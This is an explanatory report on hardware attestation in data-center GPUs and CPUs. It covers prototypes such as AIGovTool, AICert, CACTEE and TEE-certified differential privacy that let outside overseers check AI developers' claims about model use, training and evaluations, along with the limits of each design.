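# Prototypes that use attestation on current data-center GPUs to report to outside parties

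## What can a data-center GPU prove to an outside party?

Attestation is a signed statement that a piece of hardware produces about its own identity and the software and settings it runs. A remote party can check the signature instead of taking the owner's word. Since 2023, some of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most of the computing in AI data centers have supported attestation. NVIDIA, which designs these GPUs, added the feature so that companies could rent them from a cloud provider without having to trust the provider's staff. Nonprofits, researchers, AI safety institutes and a few companies have since built prototypes that use attestation to try to show people outside an AI company that its claims about a model or a training run are true.

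A developer might tell a regulator that a certain server ran a certain model, or that a training run stayed below some limit on computing. The regulator can visit the building, but a rack of GPUs looks much the same whatever it computes. Logs help only a little, because the engineers who hand them over could have edited them. A full inspection would expose the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which the developer keeps secret because they are so valuable. So the regulator needs evidence that the developer can produce but cannot forge, and that reveals little beyond the claim itself.

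### Enclaves, measurements and the parties to a check

On an ordinary server, the administrator can read any program's memory and change the program. A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a part of a processor whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or alter through software, and it can attest to the code loaded in it. On current server CPUs, the enclave is usually a confidential virtual machine, which runs a complete operating system inside the enclave. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is called Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), with a stronger variant called SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts each confidential virtual machine's memory with a separate temporary key, so an administrator who copies that memory gets only ciphertext.

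Attestation relies on measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of firmware, software or settings. A hash is a short string of digits that changes completely if one byte of the input changes. A measurement is informative only when compared with a reference value, the published measurement that a genuine, unmodified component should have.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, names the parties to an attestation in its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. One of its examples is a health-care system that might refuse to send patient records to a computer not known to be in a good state. If a hospital wants to run its records through a model on a rented server, the server is the attester and its signed measurements are the evidence. The hospital is the relying party. Few hospitals can judge a list of firmware hashes,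 so a separate service, the verifier, compares the evidence with certificates and reference values and returns a result. The hospital uses that result to decide whether to send the records. It no longer has to trust the company that owns the server, but it does have to trust the verifier and the manufacturer whose key backs the signature.

### How an H100 attests to itself

NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation chip, was the first GPU with a confidential-computing mode. In this mode the GPU works as a trusted execution environment (TEE), encrypts its traffic with the CPU and can produce an attestation report for that state. Host software on the server switches the mode on, and the change takes effect after a reset, during which the firmware wipes the GPU's memory.

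NVIDIA's own description of what follows is in a white paper, Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*. Much of the software is closed, so an independent check is worth having, and one comes from IBM Research and Ohio State University. There Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, added their own logging to the parts of the driver that NVIDIA publishes, captured the reports and certificates in transit, and compared what they found with NVIDIA's patents. They could reconstruct the sequence, though not which of two security processors on the chip signs the report: a talk by NVIDIA engineers names one and the patents name the other. (A user has to trust both processors anyway, so little hangs on it.)

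During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into fuses on each H100 chip. According to Nertney, the company keeps the public half and destroys every other copy of the private half. Outsiders have to take this claim on trust. A chain of five certificates links the key that signs reports to the individual device, the authority that provisioned it, the GPU model and finally NVIDIA's root certificate.

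When the GPU starts, secure boot lets the chip run only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) identifies two gaps in this check. Signed firmware may contain a flaw or may since have been withdrawn by NVIDIA, and anyone with access to the host can change the GPU's security settings without changing the firmware. Measured boot addresses both gaps. As the chip starts, it hashes its firmware and selected settings and stores the results for the attestation report. It also derives a fresh signing key, the attestation key, from its fused secret and some of the firmware measurements, so the key depends on the firmware the chip started with.

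Next, the GPU needs an encrypted channel to the CPU, because the server's operator can tap the PCIe bus, the standard connection between a server's processor and its add-in cards. The NVIDIA driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, agrees on a shared secret with the GPU through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a key even if others overhear every message. All later keys come from this secret. Programs and data then cross in encrypted form through a "bounce buffer", a stretch of ordinary memory whose contents the operator can read but not decrypt. This extra step slows things down somewhat. Inside the GPU package, the computation runs on unencrypted data, and hardware firewalls keep the host out.

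An operator could still fool the verifier by saving a good report, loading vulnerable firmware and then sending the saved report. To prevent this, the verifier supplies a nonce, a random number of at least 128 bits that is used only once, and the GPU includes it in the report before signing. In NVIDIA's workflow, the software kit that requests the report also generates the nonce, which suits a tenant who runs the kit. A remote overseer would have to generate the nonce independently, because a nonce chosen by the developer's own software shows only the developer that the report is fresh.

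The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one measured component, and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The GPU signs the report with the attestation key and returns it to the software in the confidential virtual machine. That software forwards the report and the certificates to a verifier.

For most users the verifier is the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. Nertney lists its steps in detail. The service

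1. checks that the nonce is the expected one and that it has not recently processed the same nonce for the same device;
2. follows the certificates up to NVIDIA's root and asks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them;
3. verifies the signature on the report;
4. fetches the reference values for that driver version and GPU model, and checks their signature and revocation status in turn;
5. compares the measurements with the reference values and applies a policy to any mismatch, since the owner of the verifier may decide to tolerate a known difference;
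6. issues a signed token with the result, which expires after a set time.

The relying party checks the signature on the token against NVIDIA's published keys and applies its own policy. The software in the virtual machine normally sets the GPU to its ready state, in which it accepts work, only after a successful check.

A user can also run NVIDIA's verifier locally, inside the confidential virtual machine. Gu and colleagues found that this verifier discards the root certificate supplied by the driver and uses its own copy, so that a tampered driver cannot substitute a false one. But the local verifier still takes its reference values and revocation lists from NVIDIA, and both can become outdated on a machine with no network connection. Either way, NVIDIA makes the chip, controls the root of the certificate chain and publishes the reference values, so a relying party has no second source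 to compare those values with.

### Why the CPU has to attest as well

A passed check establishes that a genuine H100 is in the expected state, but not what is giving it instructions. The GPU gets its programs and data from the confidential virtual machine, which also has full privileges to configure it. Anyone who breaks into the virtual machine therefore bypasses the GPU's protection without attacking the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite published flaws in both Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machine technology that the manufacturers have had to mitigate with firmware updates, so a relying party also needs to know the CPU's firmware version.

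Intel (2026) states in the documentation for its Trust Authority attestation service that a GPU alone is not a complete TEE, and recommends composite attestation, which gives one checked result covering both the CPU's TEE and the GPU's. *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs*, by Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues at Intel and NVIDIA, describes the procedure. Client software in the confidential virtual machine gets a nonce from Intel's service, collects evidence from the CPU and the GPU, and sends the evidence to the service. Intel's service verifies the CPU evidence and passes the GPU evidence to NVIDIA, which returns a signed token. Intel's service checks that token and includes it in a single Intel token for the relying party. One request can cover up to eight GPUs. The procedure depends on both companies' services, so if NVIDIA's is down, Intel's issues no token. Intel now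 offers a local alternative to calling NVIDIA's service, but it still depends on NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status.

The composite result also identifies the software on the CPU side. The CPU's report contains a measurement of the confidential virtual machine, so a relying party can tell which software obtained the GPU's report and is at the other end of the encrypted session. A GPU report alone could come from an uncompromised H100 controlled by an unknown program.

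Composite attestation can also control access to secrets. In Yeluri and colleagues' design for confidential training, the model and training data stay encrypted until a key service verifies that both the CPU and the GPU have passed attestation. If either fails, the service withholds the keys and the application stops. The hospital in the earlier example could protect its records the same way, without anyone having to read a token by hand.

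Servers had a form of attestation long before GPUs did. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip on the motherboard that records measurements of the server as it boots. Each stage of the boot software hashes the next one and sends the hash to the TPM, which combines it with the value in a register. Software can add to this register but cannot rewrite it until the next restart. On request, the TPM signs the registers together with a nonce. Cloud providers offer a software version, called a virtual TPM (vTPM), to the virtual machines they rent out.

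A TPM provides evidence about a server's firmware, boot loader, operating system and any other files the operating system is configured to measure. Software on the CPU takes these measurements. The GPU boots separately, under its own security processors, and a TPM holds no signed record of the GPU's firmware or of whether confidential-computing mode is on. A TPM also does not stop an administrator from reading a program's memory, and the administrator may be able to change the program after the TPM has recorded its hash. A provider that controls a vTPM, which is a TPM implemented in software, could in principle control its contents unless the vTPM runs inside an enclave. The advantage of both TPMs and vTPMs is that they work on servers whose GPUs have no confidential-computing mode.

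### What the GPU's evidence contains

A relying party usually sees the verifier's token and not the raw report. Intel publishes a sample token for a server with Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper. The main entries for one GPU are these:

| Entry | Value in the sample | What it tells a relying party |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identifier | a 48-digit number | which individual chip produced the report |
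| Hardware model | GB100 | a chip of the Blackwell generation |
| Nonce | 64 hexadecimal digits, marked as matching | the report answers this request and is not a recording |
| Secure boot | true | the chip accepted only signed firmware |
| Debug status | disabled | debugging access is off |
| Driver version | 590.48.01 | which reference values apply to the driver |
| GPU firmware version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | which reference values apply to the firmware |
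| Measurement result | success | the measurements agree with the reference values |
| Certificate status | valid, not revoked | NVIDIA still vouches for the device |

The measurements in a GPU's attestation token don't identify the model it is running. They cover firmware and configuration, while the weights are data that a program copies into the GPU's memory after the GPU has started. A GPU that serves a chatbot and one that trains a weapons model would return the same token if their drivers and settings were the same.

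None of the entries records the number of operations either. An observer could infer a good deal about how busy the GPU is from its performance counters, but confidential-computing mode disables them because a snooping host could use them to learn what a tenant is doing. NVIDIA offers a developer setting that restores the counters but weakens protection. The mode that produces the evidence therefore also removes the chip's most obvious source of usage data for an overseer who wants to know the size of a training run, so any count of operations has to come from software.

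The token also omits the GPU's location. Its identifier singles out a chip, so an overseer with a register of which chip went to which buyer can tell whose chip replied, but not whether the chip is still in the same country. The token describes the GPU at the moment of signing, so it gives little evidence about the hour before. Yeluri and colleagues note that a user can run attestation at launch and repeat it during a run, at intervals set by the user's policy.

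### How evidence comes to concern a workload

To prove that a model got a particular score, and not only that the GPU is sound, software inside the confidential virtual machine has to add information about the workload to the evidence. Both Intel's and AMD's CPU report formats include a 64-byte field that this software can fill with any data. The CPU signs the field together with its measurement of the virtual machine.

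Suppose that a regulator wants to know how a model with weights W scores on a test T. The developer and the regulator agree on a program, preferably a short one, that loads the weights, hashes them, runs the test on the GPU and obtains a score s. The regulator supplies a nonce n. At the end the program computes

d = H( H(W) ‖ H(T) ‖ s ‖ n ),

where H is a hash function and ‖ means that the program joins the items end to end, and it writes d into the 64-byte field. The developer sends the regulator the two hashes, the score, and the reports of the CPU and the GPU. The regulator recomputes d and compares it with the signed field. It also builds the agreed program and its virtual machine from source, works out what their measurement should be, and looks for that value in the CPU's report. If all of this agrees and the GPU passes its own check, the regulator can conclude that the agreed program,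 on genuine hardware in its protected state, read a file with the hash H(W) and arrived at the score s. It has not seen the weights.

Evidence from the GPU alone is also limited because the GPU's report does not measure the code that the GPU runs for the test. The GPU receives that code from the confidential virtual machine over the encrypted session, so the CPU's measurement of the virtual machine covers it indirectly.

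This scheme relies mainly on the agreed program, because the CPU signs the contents of the 64-byte field without checking whether they are true. If the developer had written the program alone and kept it private, d could be the hash of anything. The initial measurement covers the virtual machine only as it was at launch, so it misses any program the machine downloads afterwards unless something trusted measures that program too (Intel's technology has extra registers for this, which software can extend while the machine runs). A hash also identifies a file but doesn't describe it. If the developer has already published H(W) as the fingerprint of its commercial model, the regulator knows that the tested file is the published one. Showing that customers get the same file requires separate evidence from the servers they use.

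### Which GPUs can do this

Confidential computing mode is common on recent hardware. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute* page, early access on the H100 began in July 2023 and general access was announced on April 25, 2024. NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have authenticated their firmware since the V100, but the on-chip root of trust and measured boot that attestation needs arrived with the Hopper generation. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list four Hopper GPUs: the H100, the H200, and the H800 and H20, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules.

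Blackwell GPUs, including the B200, B300 and RTX PRO 6000, also support it. On eight-GPU B200 and B300 servers, NVIDIA extends the protection across all eight GPUs and encrypts the links between them. Blackwell also adds a direct encrypted path between CPU and GPU that eliminates the bounce buffer, but Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) note in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the CPU and any switch between the two must support this path.

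The newest platform is Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page describes as a single protected domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA says these racks are already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. Attesting a whole rack is harder than attesting a card. The programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) lists an NVIDIA talk on the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and network switches as one system. The talk also covers "out-of-band" attestation, which bypasses the server's main software. An overseer might find this more useful than rack-level attestation, because it could work without the cooperation of whatever program is using the GPU.

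The H100 supports confidential computing, but this mode is off in standard operation, and the host decides when to turn it on.

### Checking a landlord and checking an owner

NVIDIA designed the mode for cloud customers who do not trust their provider. According to Nertney's white paper, it aims to stop the host from reading or altering the code and data in a customer's virtual machine, and to withstand basic physical attacks such as a probe on the bus. Sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service are outside its scope. Gu and colleagues describe the adversary as either an outside attacker who has broken into the cloud's management system or a malicious administrator at the cloud company.

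This suits the hospital, which chooses the software in the virtual machine and so has no reason to doubt it. The hospital only needs to know whether the cloud company can interfere. An overseer of AI developers, however, wants to test the developer's own claims. A developer that owns its data center is both host and tenant, since it administers the servers and writes the software inside the confidential virtual machines. It also has the chips in its own building for years and, with enough money and motive, could try the physical attacks that NVIDIA left out of scope.

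The exclusion of denial of service matters more for an overseer than for a cloud customer. If a cloud company refuses to switch on the protected mode, the hospital gets no valid report and keeps its records in-house, without harm. But a developer can leave the mode off on half of its GPUs and give the overseer valid reports from the other half. Those reports would not reveal that the remaining GPUs exist, so the overseer would need some other way to count them.

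## What did the first demonstrations certify about a model's use and its training?

Two small organisations, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Paris startup Mithril Security, built the first of these prototypes together. FLI campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and Mithril wrote software for enclaves. AIGovTool, released in November 2023, let a model's owner control how a customer used the model. AICert, announced in July 2024, recorded how a developer had fine-tuned a model, that is, continued training an existing model on a smaller dataset. Neither used the H100's confidential-computing mode. AIGovTool ran on CPUs, and AICert took its evidence from the vTPM of a rented server.

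### A model on loan

A customer who runs a company's model on the customer's own servers can copy it without the company noticing. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) calls the company the custodian and the customer the borrower, and uses the hypothetical example of the United States leasing advanced models to allied countries. The custodian wants to keep the weights unreadable, track how much the borrower uses the model, and have an off-switch that the borrower cannot remove.

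AIGovTool used Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an enclave technology that protects a single application instead of a whole virtual machine. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* sets out the procedure:

1. The custodian sends the borrower a program to run in an enclave. The program contains no model.
2. The custodian starts a server of its own and sets how many requests the borrower's users may make.
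3. The program starts on the borrower's machine, contacts the custodian's server and sends an attestation report. If the report shows the expected program in a genuine enclave, the two sides agree on an encryption key.
4. The custodian sends the weights, which only the enclave can decrypt.
5. Before it answers a user's request, the enclave asks the custodian's server whether that user has any requests left.
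6. When a user runs out, the enclave asks for more, and the custodian agrees or refuses.

Step 5 gives the custodian an off-switch. If the custodian turns its server off, the enclave gets no approval and refuses every request. A borrower could try to delete the check, but the altered program would have a different measurement, so the custodian would never send it the weights. The drawback is that the borrower's service stops whenever the custodian's server is unreachable, even by accident.

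Mithril showed both functions with COVIDNet, a small network that looks for signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. COVIDNet is a public model that stood in for a secret one, so the trial put nothing valuable at risk. Mithril's "compute budget" is simply a number of requests. This works well enough for an image classifier, since every image takes about the same amount of computing. One request to a language model may involve ten words or a hundred pages, so a count of requests would be a poor measure of computing, and it would not record what users asked for.

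In the leasing scenario, the borrower is under suspicion and also holds the machine, a condition the trial did not test. Mithril's instructions are for deploying the enclave on SGX machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where a borrower has no physical access to the processor. FLI wrote that the prototype was "not necessarily deployable as is" because CPUs are slow for this work and some known hardware attacks still needed countermeasures.

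AIGovTool builds on BlindAI, Mithril's earlier software for running models in SGX. Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi audited BlindAI for the security firm Quarkslab by reviewing published attacks on SGX, defining a threat model and testing the software. Millet reports in *Mithril Security Summer Update* that they found no vulnerabilities. But the audit covered only BlindAI, which Mithril had already stopped maintaining when it released AIGovTool.

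The relying party in this design is the custodian, who supplies the enclave program and so has good reason to trust it. A regulator in that role would first have to read and approve the program.

### One fine-tuning job and its certificate

AICert turned from certifying how a model is used to certifying how it was trained. A regulator who doubts a developer's account of a training run cannot check it by repeating the run. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) explains that the same code and data can yield different weights each time, and that a large run costs too much to repeat. A record therefore has to be made during training. AICert's record is an AI bill of materials, a list of what went into a model, which a vTPM signs together with a hash of the finished weights.

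The code repository, Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), defaults to an Azure virtual machine with an A100. This GPU is from the NVIDIA generation before the H100 and has no confidential-computing mode. The documentation's home page, Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!*, nevertheless lists GPU support as "coming soon". AICert uses Axolotl, an open-source tool, for fine-tuning. Mithril's sample job further trains TinyLlama, a public language model with 1.1 billion parameters, on a small public dataset called alpaca_2k_test. The configuration file specifies the exact versions of the model and dataset.

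Software can only add to a TPM's numbered registers. Each addition replaces the old value R with

R′ = H( R ‖ h ),

where h is the new hash, H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two strings. The final value therefore depends on every hash that went in and on their order. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* and Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* describe which items go where, and the repository adds the details of the boot registers:

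| When | What the machine hashes | Register | What a user compares the result with |
|---|---|---|---|
| At boot | firmware | 0 to 3 | values that Mithril's tool recorded when it built the system image |
| At boot | the operating system's kernel and startup files | 4 | the same recorded values |
| At boot | kernel command line and system extensions | 12 and 13 | zero, because the image allows neither |
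| When the AICert server starts | the server's certificate for encrypted connections | 15 | the certificate itself, by hand |
| Before training | the base model, the dataset and other inputs | 14 | hashes of the named public files, by hand |
| After training | the output weights | 8 | the hash of the model file the user holds, by hand |

When training ends, the AICert server requests a quote, which is the vTPM's signed copy of the registers, and sends it to the developer's computer with the new weights. The developer can pass the quote on to anyone who wants to check it.

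A user runs a command that checks the signature and compares the boot registers with the recorded values. The rest is manual. For TinyLlama, the user downloads the stated versions of the model and the dataset and hashes them. If they are the only two inputs and the register starts at zero, its final value should be

H( H( 0 ‖ h₁ ) ‖ h₂ ),

with h₁ the hash of the model and h₂ that of the dataset. The user then hashes the fine-tuned weights and repeats the exercise for register 8. No step involves training anything, so the check takes a tiny fraction of the effort that went into the job.

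AICert runs Axolotl in a container with no outside connection so that the job cannot fetch an unlisted dataset during training. The system image also contains firewall rules that block nearly all traffic. If a developer changed these rules, the value of register 4 would change, and the client would refuse to connect to the server.

### Claims that a hash can and cannot support

In their announcement, Aguirre and Millet wrote that a user could confirm from the certificate that fine-tuning had stayed within the expected amount of computing, used no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoors (hidden behaviours that appear only when the model meets some trigger). They also listed AICert's limits. It covered fine-tuning but not training from scratch, needed an Azure account and Azure GPUs, and accepted only data publicly available online. No third party had audited it or tested its robustness.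 It also did not yet address poisoned models or datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about backdoors.

The certificate does identify the dataset and the model. If the hash in the certificate matches a public dataset, and the machine was what it appeared to be, the job read that dataset. A user who downloads a model from a public site can also check whether it is the file the certified job produced, which was Mithril's original concern. In 2023 the company altered an open model to spread misinformation and uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face to show that standard benchmarks would not reveal the change.

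Someone has to read the dataset to find out whether it contains a copyrighted novel. Anyone can do this with a public dataset, and the hash then ties what they find to the model. If the dataset is private, an outsider learns only that the developer has committed to a particular file. In a dispute, a court could still order the developer to hand over the data and check it against the hash.

The claim is weaker still because the fine-tuning started from TinyLlama, whose makers had already trained it on a far larger body of text, and no certificate covers that training. If the original data had included pirated books, or the base model had contained a backdoor, AICert would still issue a valid certificate for the fine-tuning. A poisoned example in the new dataset would also go unnoticed, since the machine hashes it along with everything else. Mithril Security's documentation acknowledges that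 AICert does not audit code or data for threats, and that others have to inspect both, as well as AICert's own software.

The certificate's figure for computing comes from the trainer, the software library that runs the training loop. Mithril Security prefers this figure to multiplying the GPU's peak speed by the duration of the run, because a GPU rarely works at its peak. The trainer's figure is probably more accurate, but it is only as reliable as the program that calculated it, whereas an overseer who multiplies peak speed by time gets an upper limit without trusting anyone's software. The trainer is part of the measured image, so the developer cannot replace it unnoticed, which makes its figure more trustworthy than one in an ordinary log. The figure covers only this job and leaves out the much larger amount of computing that went into TinyLlama.

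All of this depends on trusting Microsoft, the cloud provider. Mithril Security's overview treats the AI developer as untrusted and the cloud provider as trusted, since the provider administers the machine and supplies the vTPM. This trust model doesn't cover a developer that trains in its own cloud. Aguirre and Millet describe the TPM as measuring the whole hardware and software stack but, like any TPM, it doesn't measure the GPU's firmware.

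### What became of the code

Aguirre and Millet said the next step would be to integrate the tools with Azure's confidential GPUs. In the summer of 2024, Millet promised that AIGovTool would support GPUs by the end of the year and that confidential fine-tuning, which would keep the developer's data secret, would follow within twelve months.

The hardware arrived on time. Jehudi (2024), in *Ubuntu powers Azure's confidential AI offering*, reported on October 2 that Microsoft had made confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs generally available, and NVIDIA's Su, in *Now in General Availability*, called Azure the first cloud provider to offer them. But AICert's public repository last changed on June 25, 2024, four weeks before the tool was announced, according to a June 2025 index entry for Mithril Security's *aicert*. The record of Mithril Security's *aigovtool* (2023), as of April 2025,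 shows the last change on November 30, 2023, the day FLI announced AIGovTool. Any work on moving the two tools to confidential GPUs stayed out of their public code, at least until those 2025 dates.

Sifted, a European technology news site, reported that Mithril's founder, Daniel Huynh, had announced in early 2024 that the company would put its resources into LaVague, a tool for building AI agents that operate websites. Unnamed sources told Sifted that H Company, another French startup, bought Mithril in the second half of that year, and one of them said Huynh had since left. So Mithril made its promises about confidential GPUs after it had changed direction. The repository still contains a warning not to use AICert in production.

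### Certifying what a file contains

AICert left open how a developer could prove something about data that outsiders may not read. One answer is property attestation, which gives evidence about a property of the data or model, such as its size or composition, instead of its exact identity.

*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) explores ways to do this without enclaves. A company might need to show, for example, that a certain share of its training records came from women. Handing the records to an inspector would breach their confidentiality, and a dishonest company could hand over a different set. The paper instead adapts a known privacy attack. The inspector trains many models on data with the required property and many on data without it, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the parameters in their first layer. The inspector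 then applies the classifier to the company's model. Since a classifier can be wrong, the paper also considers a cryptographic method, in which the company splits its data into encoded shares for two servers that compute the property together. It also considers a hybrid of the two methods.

*Laminator* (2024), by Vasisht Duddu, Lachlan Gunn and N. Asokan, runs training, testing or the calculation of a dataset statistic inside an SGX enclave. The enclave measures the inputs and outputs and signs a statement with a key that never leaves it. The signature exists only if the statement held when the program ran. Laminator would let developers attach a signature to each entry in the model cards and datasheets they already publish, which are short documents about how a model behaves or where a dataset came from. However, it shares AIGovTool's main weakness. SGX has limited memory and can't use a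 GPU, so Laminator is restricted to small models and datasets.

A trusted party can also give a hash meaning by inspecting the file once. In the version of property attestation that *PAL\*M* (2026) describes for large generative models, the party checking the evidence gets the expected measurement from a trusted authority, which vouches that the measurement corresponds to the desired property. An authority could examine a dataset in private, then publish its hash and vouch that the dataset contains no pirated books. AICert's certificate would then support the claim about copyright for the fine-tuning data, provided the authority had checked the dataset properly. PAL\*M also lets one party request evidence from the developer's machine and another read it later, so a regulator could examine evidence that someone else had collected.

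### Certificates from a confidential H100

At a workshop in April 2026, Istemi Ekin Akkus and Ivica Rimac of Nokia Bell Labs presented a system that brought property certificates to the hardware that AICert was supposed to move to (Akkus and Rimac, 2026, *CACTEE*). It runs on Azure and uses two enclaves. A small SGX enclave acts as a controller, and a confidential virtual machine with an H100 does the heavy computation. The virtual machine runs on an AMD processor and is protected by SEV-SNP.

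The controller creates the virtual machine, attests it and keeps the only administrative access to it. An asset's owner first attests the controller, then uploads the asset with a program that computes whatever property the owner wants to certify. Inside the virtual machine the program runs without a network connection. It can read its inputs but cannot change them, and it writes its findings to a separate folder. The controller then issues a certificate that contains

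- the hashes of the program, its inputs and its outputs, and of the service that ran them;
- the location of the virtual machine and the estimated energy use;
- the controller's SGX attestation, which includes a hash of its public key, and a signature made with the matching private key.

A buyer or an auditor checks the attestation, uses the key to check the signature, and compares the hashes with the expected values. The certificate remains valid after the enclave is gone, so an auditor can still check it a year later. It does not include a report from the H100, and the recipient must trust that the controller's published code attested the virtual machine properly.

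Akkus and Rimac tried the system on twelve public assets: six datasets, three models and three pieces of software.

| Asset | What the program did | Input size | Time | Estimated energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | extracted image metadata | 6.5 GB | 9 min | 10 Wh |
| Rust and Swift code from a public collection | counted licences and the languages of comments | 6.2 GB | 2 h 59 min | 198 Wh |
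| SmolLM-135M, a small language model | scored it on GPQA, a test of science questions | 2.2 GB | 1 h 5 min | 119 Wh |
| Linux kernel for the Raspberry Pi | compiled it | 0.2 GB | 59 min | 68 Wh |

The licence count comes close to what AICert promised about copyright. An auditor could use such a certificate to learn how many files in a private dataset carry a particular licence without seeing the files. The count would still be wrong if someone had attached the wrong licence to a file.

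None of the twelve examples is a training run. Akkus and Rimac designed CACTEE with training in mind, and a model's certificate can include the certificates of the datasets used to train it. That would create a chain from the data to the weights, but they did not build one in these trials. SmolLM-135M, with 135 million parameters, is tiny by current standards. They timed only runs inside the enclave, so the results do not show how much time the protection adds.

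The location and energy figures deserve some caution. For location, the controller records the region that Azure reports, looks up the machine's internet address in several databases and measures how long messages take to reach servers at known places. Akkus and Rimac concede that the estimate may fail near a border and that a dishonest cloud provider could redirect the traffic, although a detour would lengthen the delays. A tool derives energy use from chip specifications and manufacturers' software, because a virtual machine cannot read the power sensors directly. Akkus and Rimac also exclude physical attacks and assume that the enclaves are intact and that the asset's owner and the service provider do not collude, but a developer that ran its own servers would be both owner and provider.

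### Rechecking the work of an older GPU

Many companies will keep GPUs without a confidential-computing mode for years. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these GPUs as they are and having an enclave on the CPU recheck a random sample of their work. The aim is to certify differential privacy (DP), a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data.

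The usual way to train with this guarantee is a method called DP-SGD. A model learns from gradients, which are lists of numbers that indicate how to change the weights so that the model does better on a given example. At each step, DP-SGD shrinks any gradient whose length exceeds a limit C, sums the results and adds random noise:

g̃ = (1/B) · ( Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + z ),  z drawn from N(0, σ²C²I).

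Here gᵢ is the gradient for example i, B is the number of examples in the batch, and σ sets the amount of noise. The noise makes the model worse, so a company has a reason to leave it out and claim to have added it. A regulator who sees only the finished model would struggle to tell whether the company added the noise.

In Ge and colleagues' design, the CPU's enclave holds the trusted copy of the model and generates the noise. The GPU calculates the gradients, clips them to a maximum length C, averages them, and sends the average to the enclave. The enclave rejects any average longer than C, with a tiny allowance for rounding, and then recomputes the step itself with probability p. The GPU has to commit to its answer before the enclave decides whether to recompute, so the company cannot cheat only on the unchecked steps.

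If the company falsifies M steps and each has a chance p of being caught, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^M. With p = 0.1, that chance is 10 percent for one false step, about 65 percent for ten, and 98.5 percent for forty. The enclave ends the run at the first failed check and issues no certificate.

A CPU and a GPU add the same numbers in different orders, so rounding makes their results differ slightly. An enclave that required the results to match exactly would abort every honest run, so it has to allow a margin. A dishonest company could hide a small falsehood within that margin at every step. Ge and colleagues therefore have the enclave keep a running total of the differences and stop the run when the total passes a limit. They estimate that the margin lowers the chance of catching a forty-step attack from 98.5 to 95.8 percent at worst. The limits have to be set separately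 for each combination of GPU and CPU software, so an overseer would need to know who set them and how.

On language-model tasks, the scheme added 4.4 to 14.9 percent to the time of ordinary DP training on a GPU, whereas running everything in the CPU's enclave took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. Zero-knowledge proofs, a purely cryptographic way to prove that a calculation was correct, can require more than a thousand times the original computation, even for a model of 10 million parameters. The language models were GPT-2-medium and RoBERTa-large, both several years old. The researchers fine-tuned them with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged, so much less data has to pass between the GPU and the enclave than in full training.

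A company that takes five false training steps has a 59 percent chance of avoiding every check, but Ge and colleagues argue that it would gain little. They simulated attacks that used up to 50 false steps to pull the model toward a version trained without privacy protections. Accuracy or text quality rose by less than one point on most tasks, and by about 2.3 points on the task with the largest gain. Standard tests found no measurable increase in leakage of training data.

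This argument assumes that the company wants a better model. Someone who wanted to expose one person's record could concentrate the false steps on that record. In the worst case, this would loosen the privacy bound by a factor of roughly 2N√(M/T), where N is the number of records and T the number of steps. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this factor can reach the hundreds and that their experiments do not rule out such an attack.

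The method would also be harder to apply to ordinary training, which is what most AI rules concern. DP-SGD limits the length of every gradient, which limits how much one false step can change the model. Ordinary training may not have such a strict limit, so a single false step that the sample missed could change the model much more.

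## Can two organisations that keep secrets from each other run a joint test in an enclave?

The certificates described so far protect one party's files, but in a safety test both parties usually have secrets. The evaluator wants to keep the questions secret because a developer that has seen them can train on them, perhaps without meaning to. The developer wants to keep the model's weights secret.

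The usual arrangement is for the evaluator to send the questions to the developer's servers, where they arrive as plain text. Contracts can forbid the developer to store them, but the evaluator can't check. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in the training of about half of the 31 models they tested. The alternative is for the developer to hand over the weights. Training the most advanced commercial models costs tens of millions of dollars, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), and nobody can take back a copied file. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outsider an unprotected copy of a frontier model to keep a benchmark secret. (The problem doesn't arise for open models, since the evaluator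 can download the weights and run the test at home.)

In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator never sees the model's weights and the developer never sees the test questions. An enclave alone doesn't provide this, because it protects a tenant from the cloud company, and here two tenants need protection from each other. *Double Blind Evals* explains the extra step with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short public program that accepts two numbers, announces who is richer, deletes the numbers and shuts down. Both check the enclave's measurement to confirm that it is running this program before they send anything. It hardly matters who starts the enclave, since the only extra power that person has is to turn it off.
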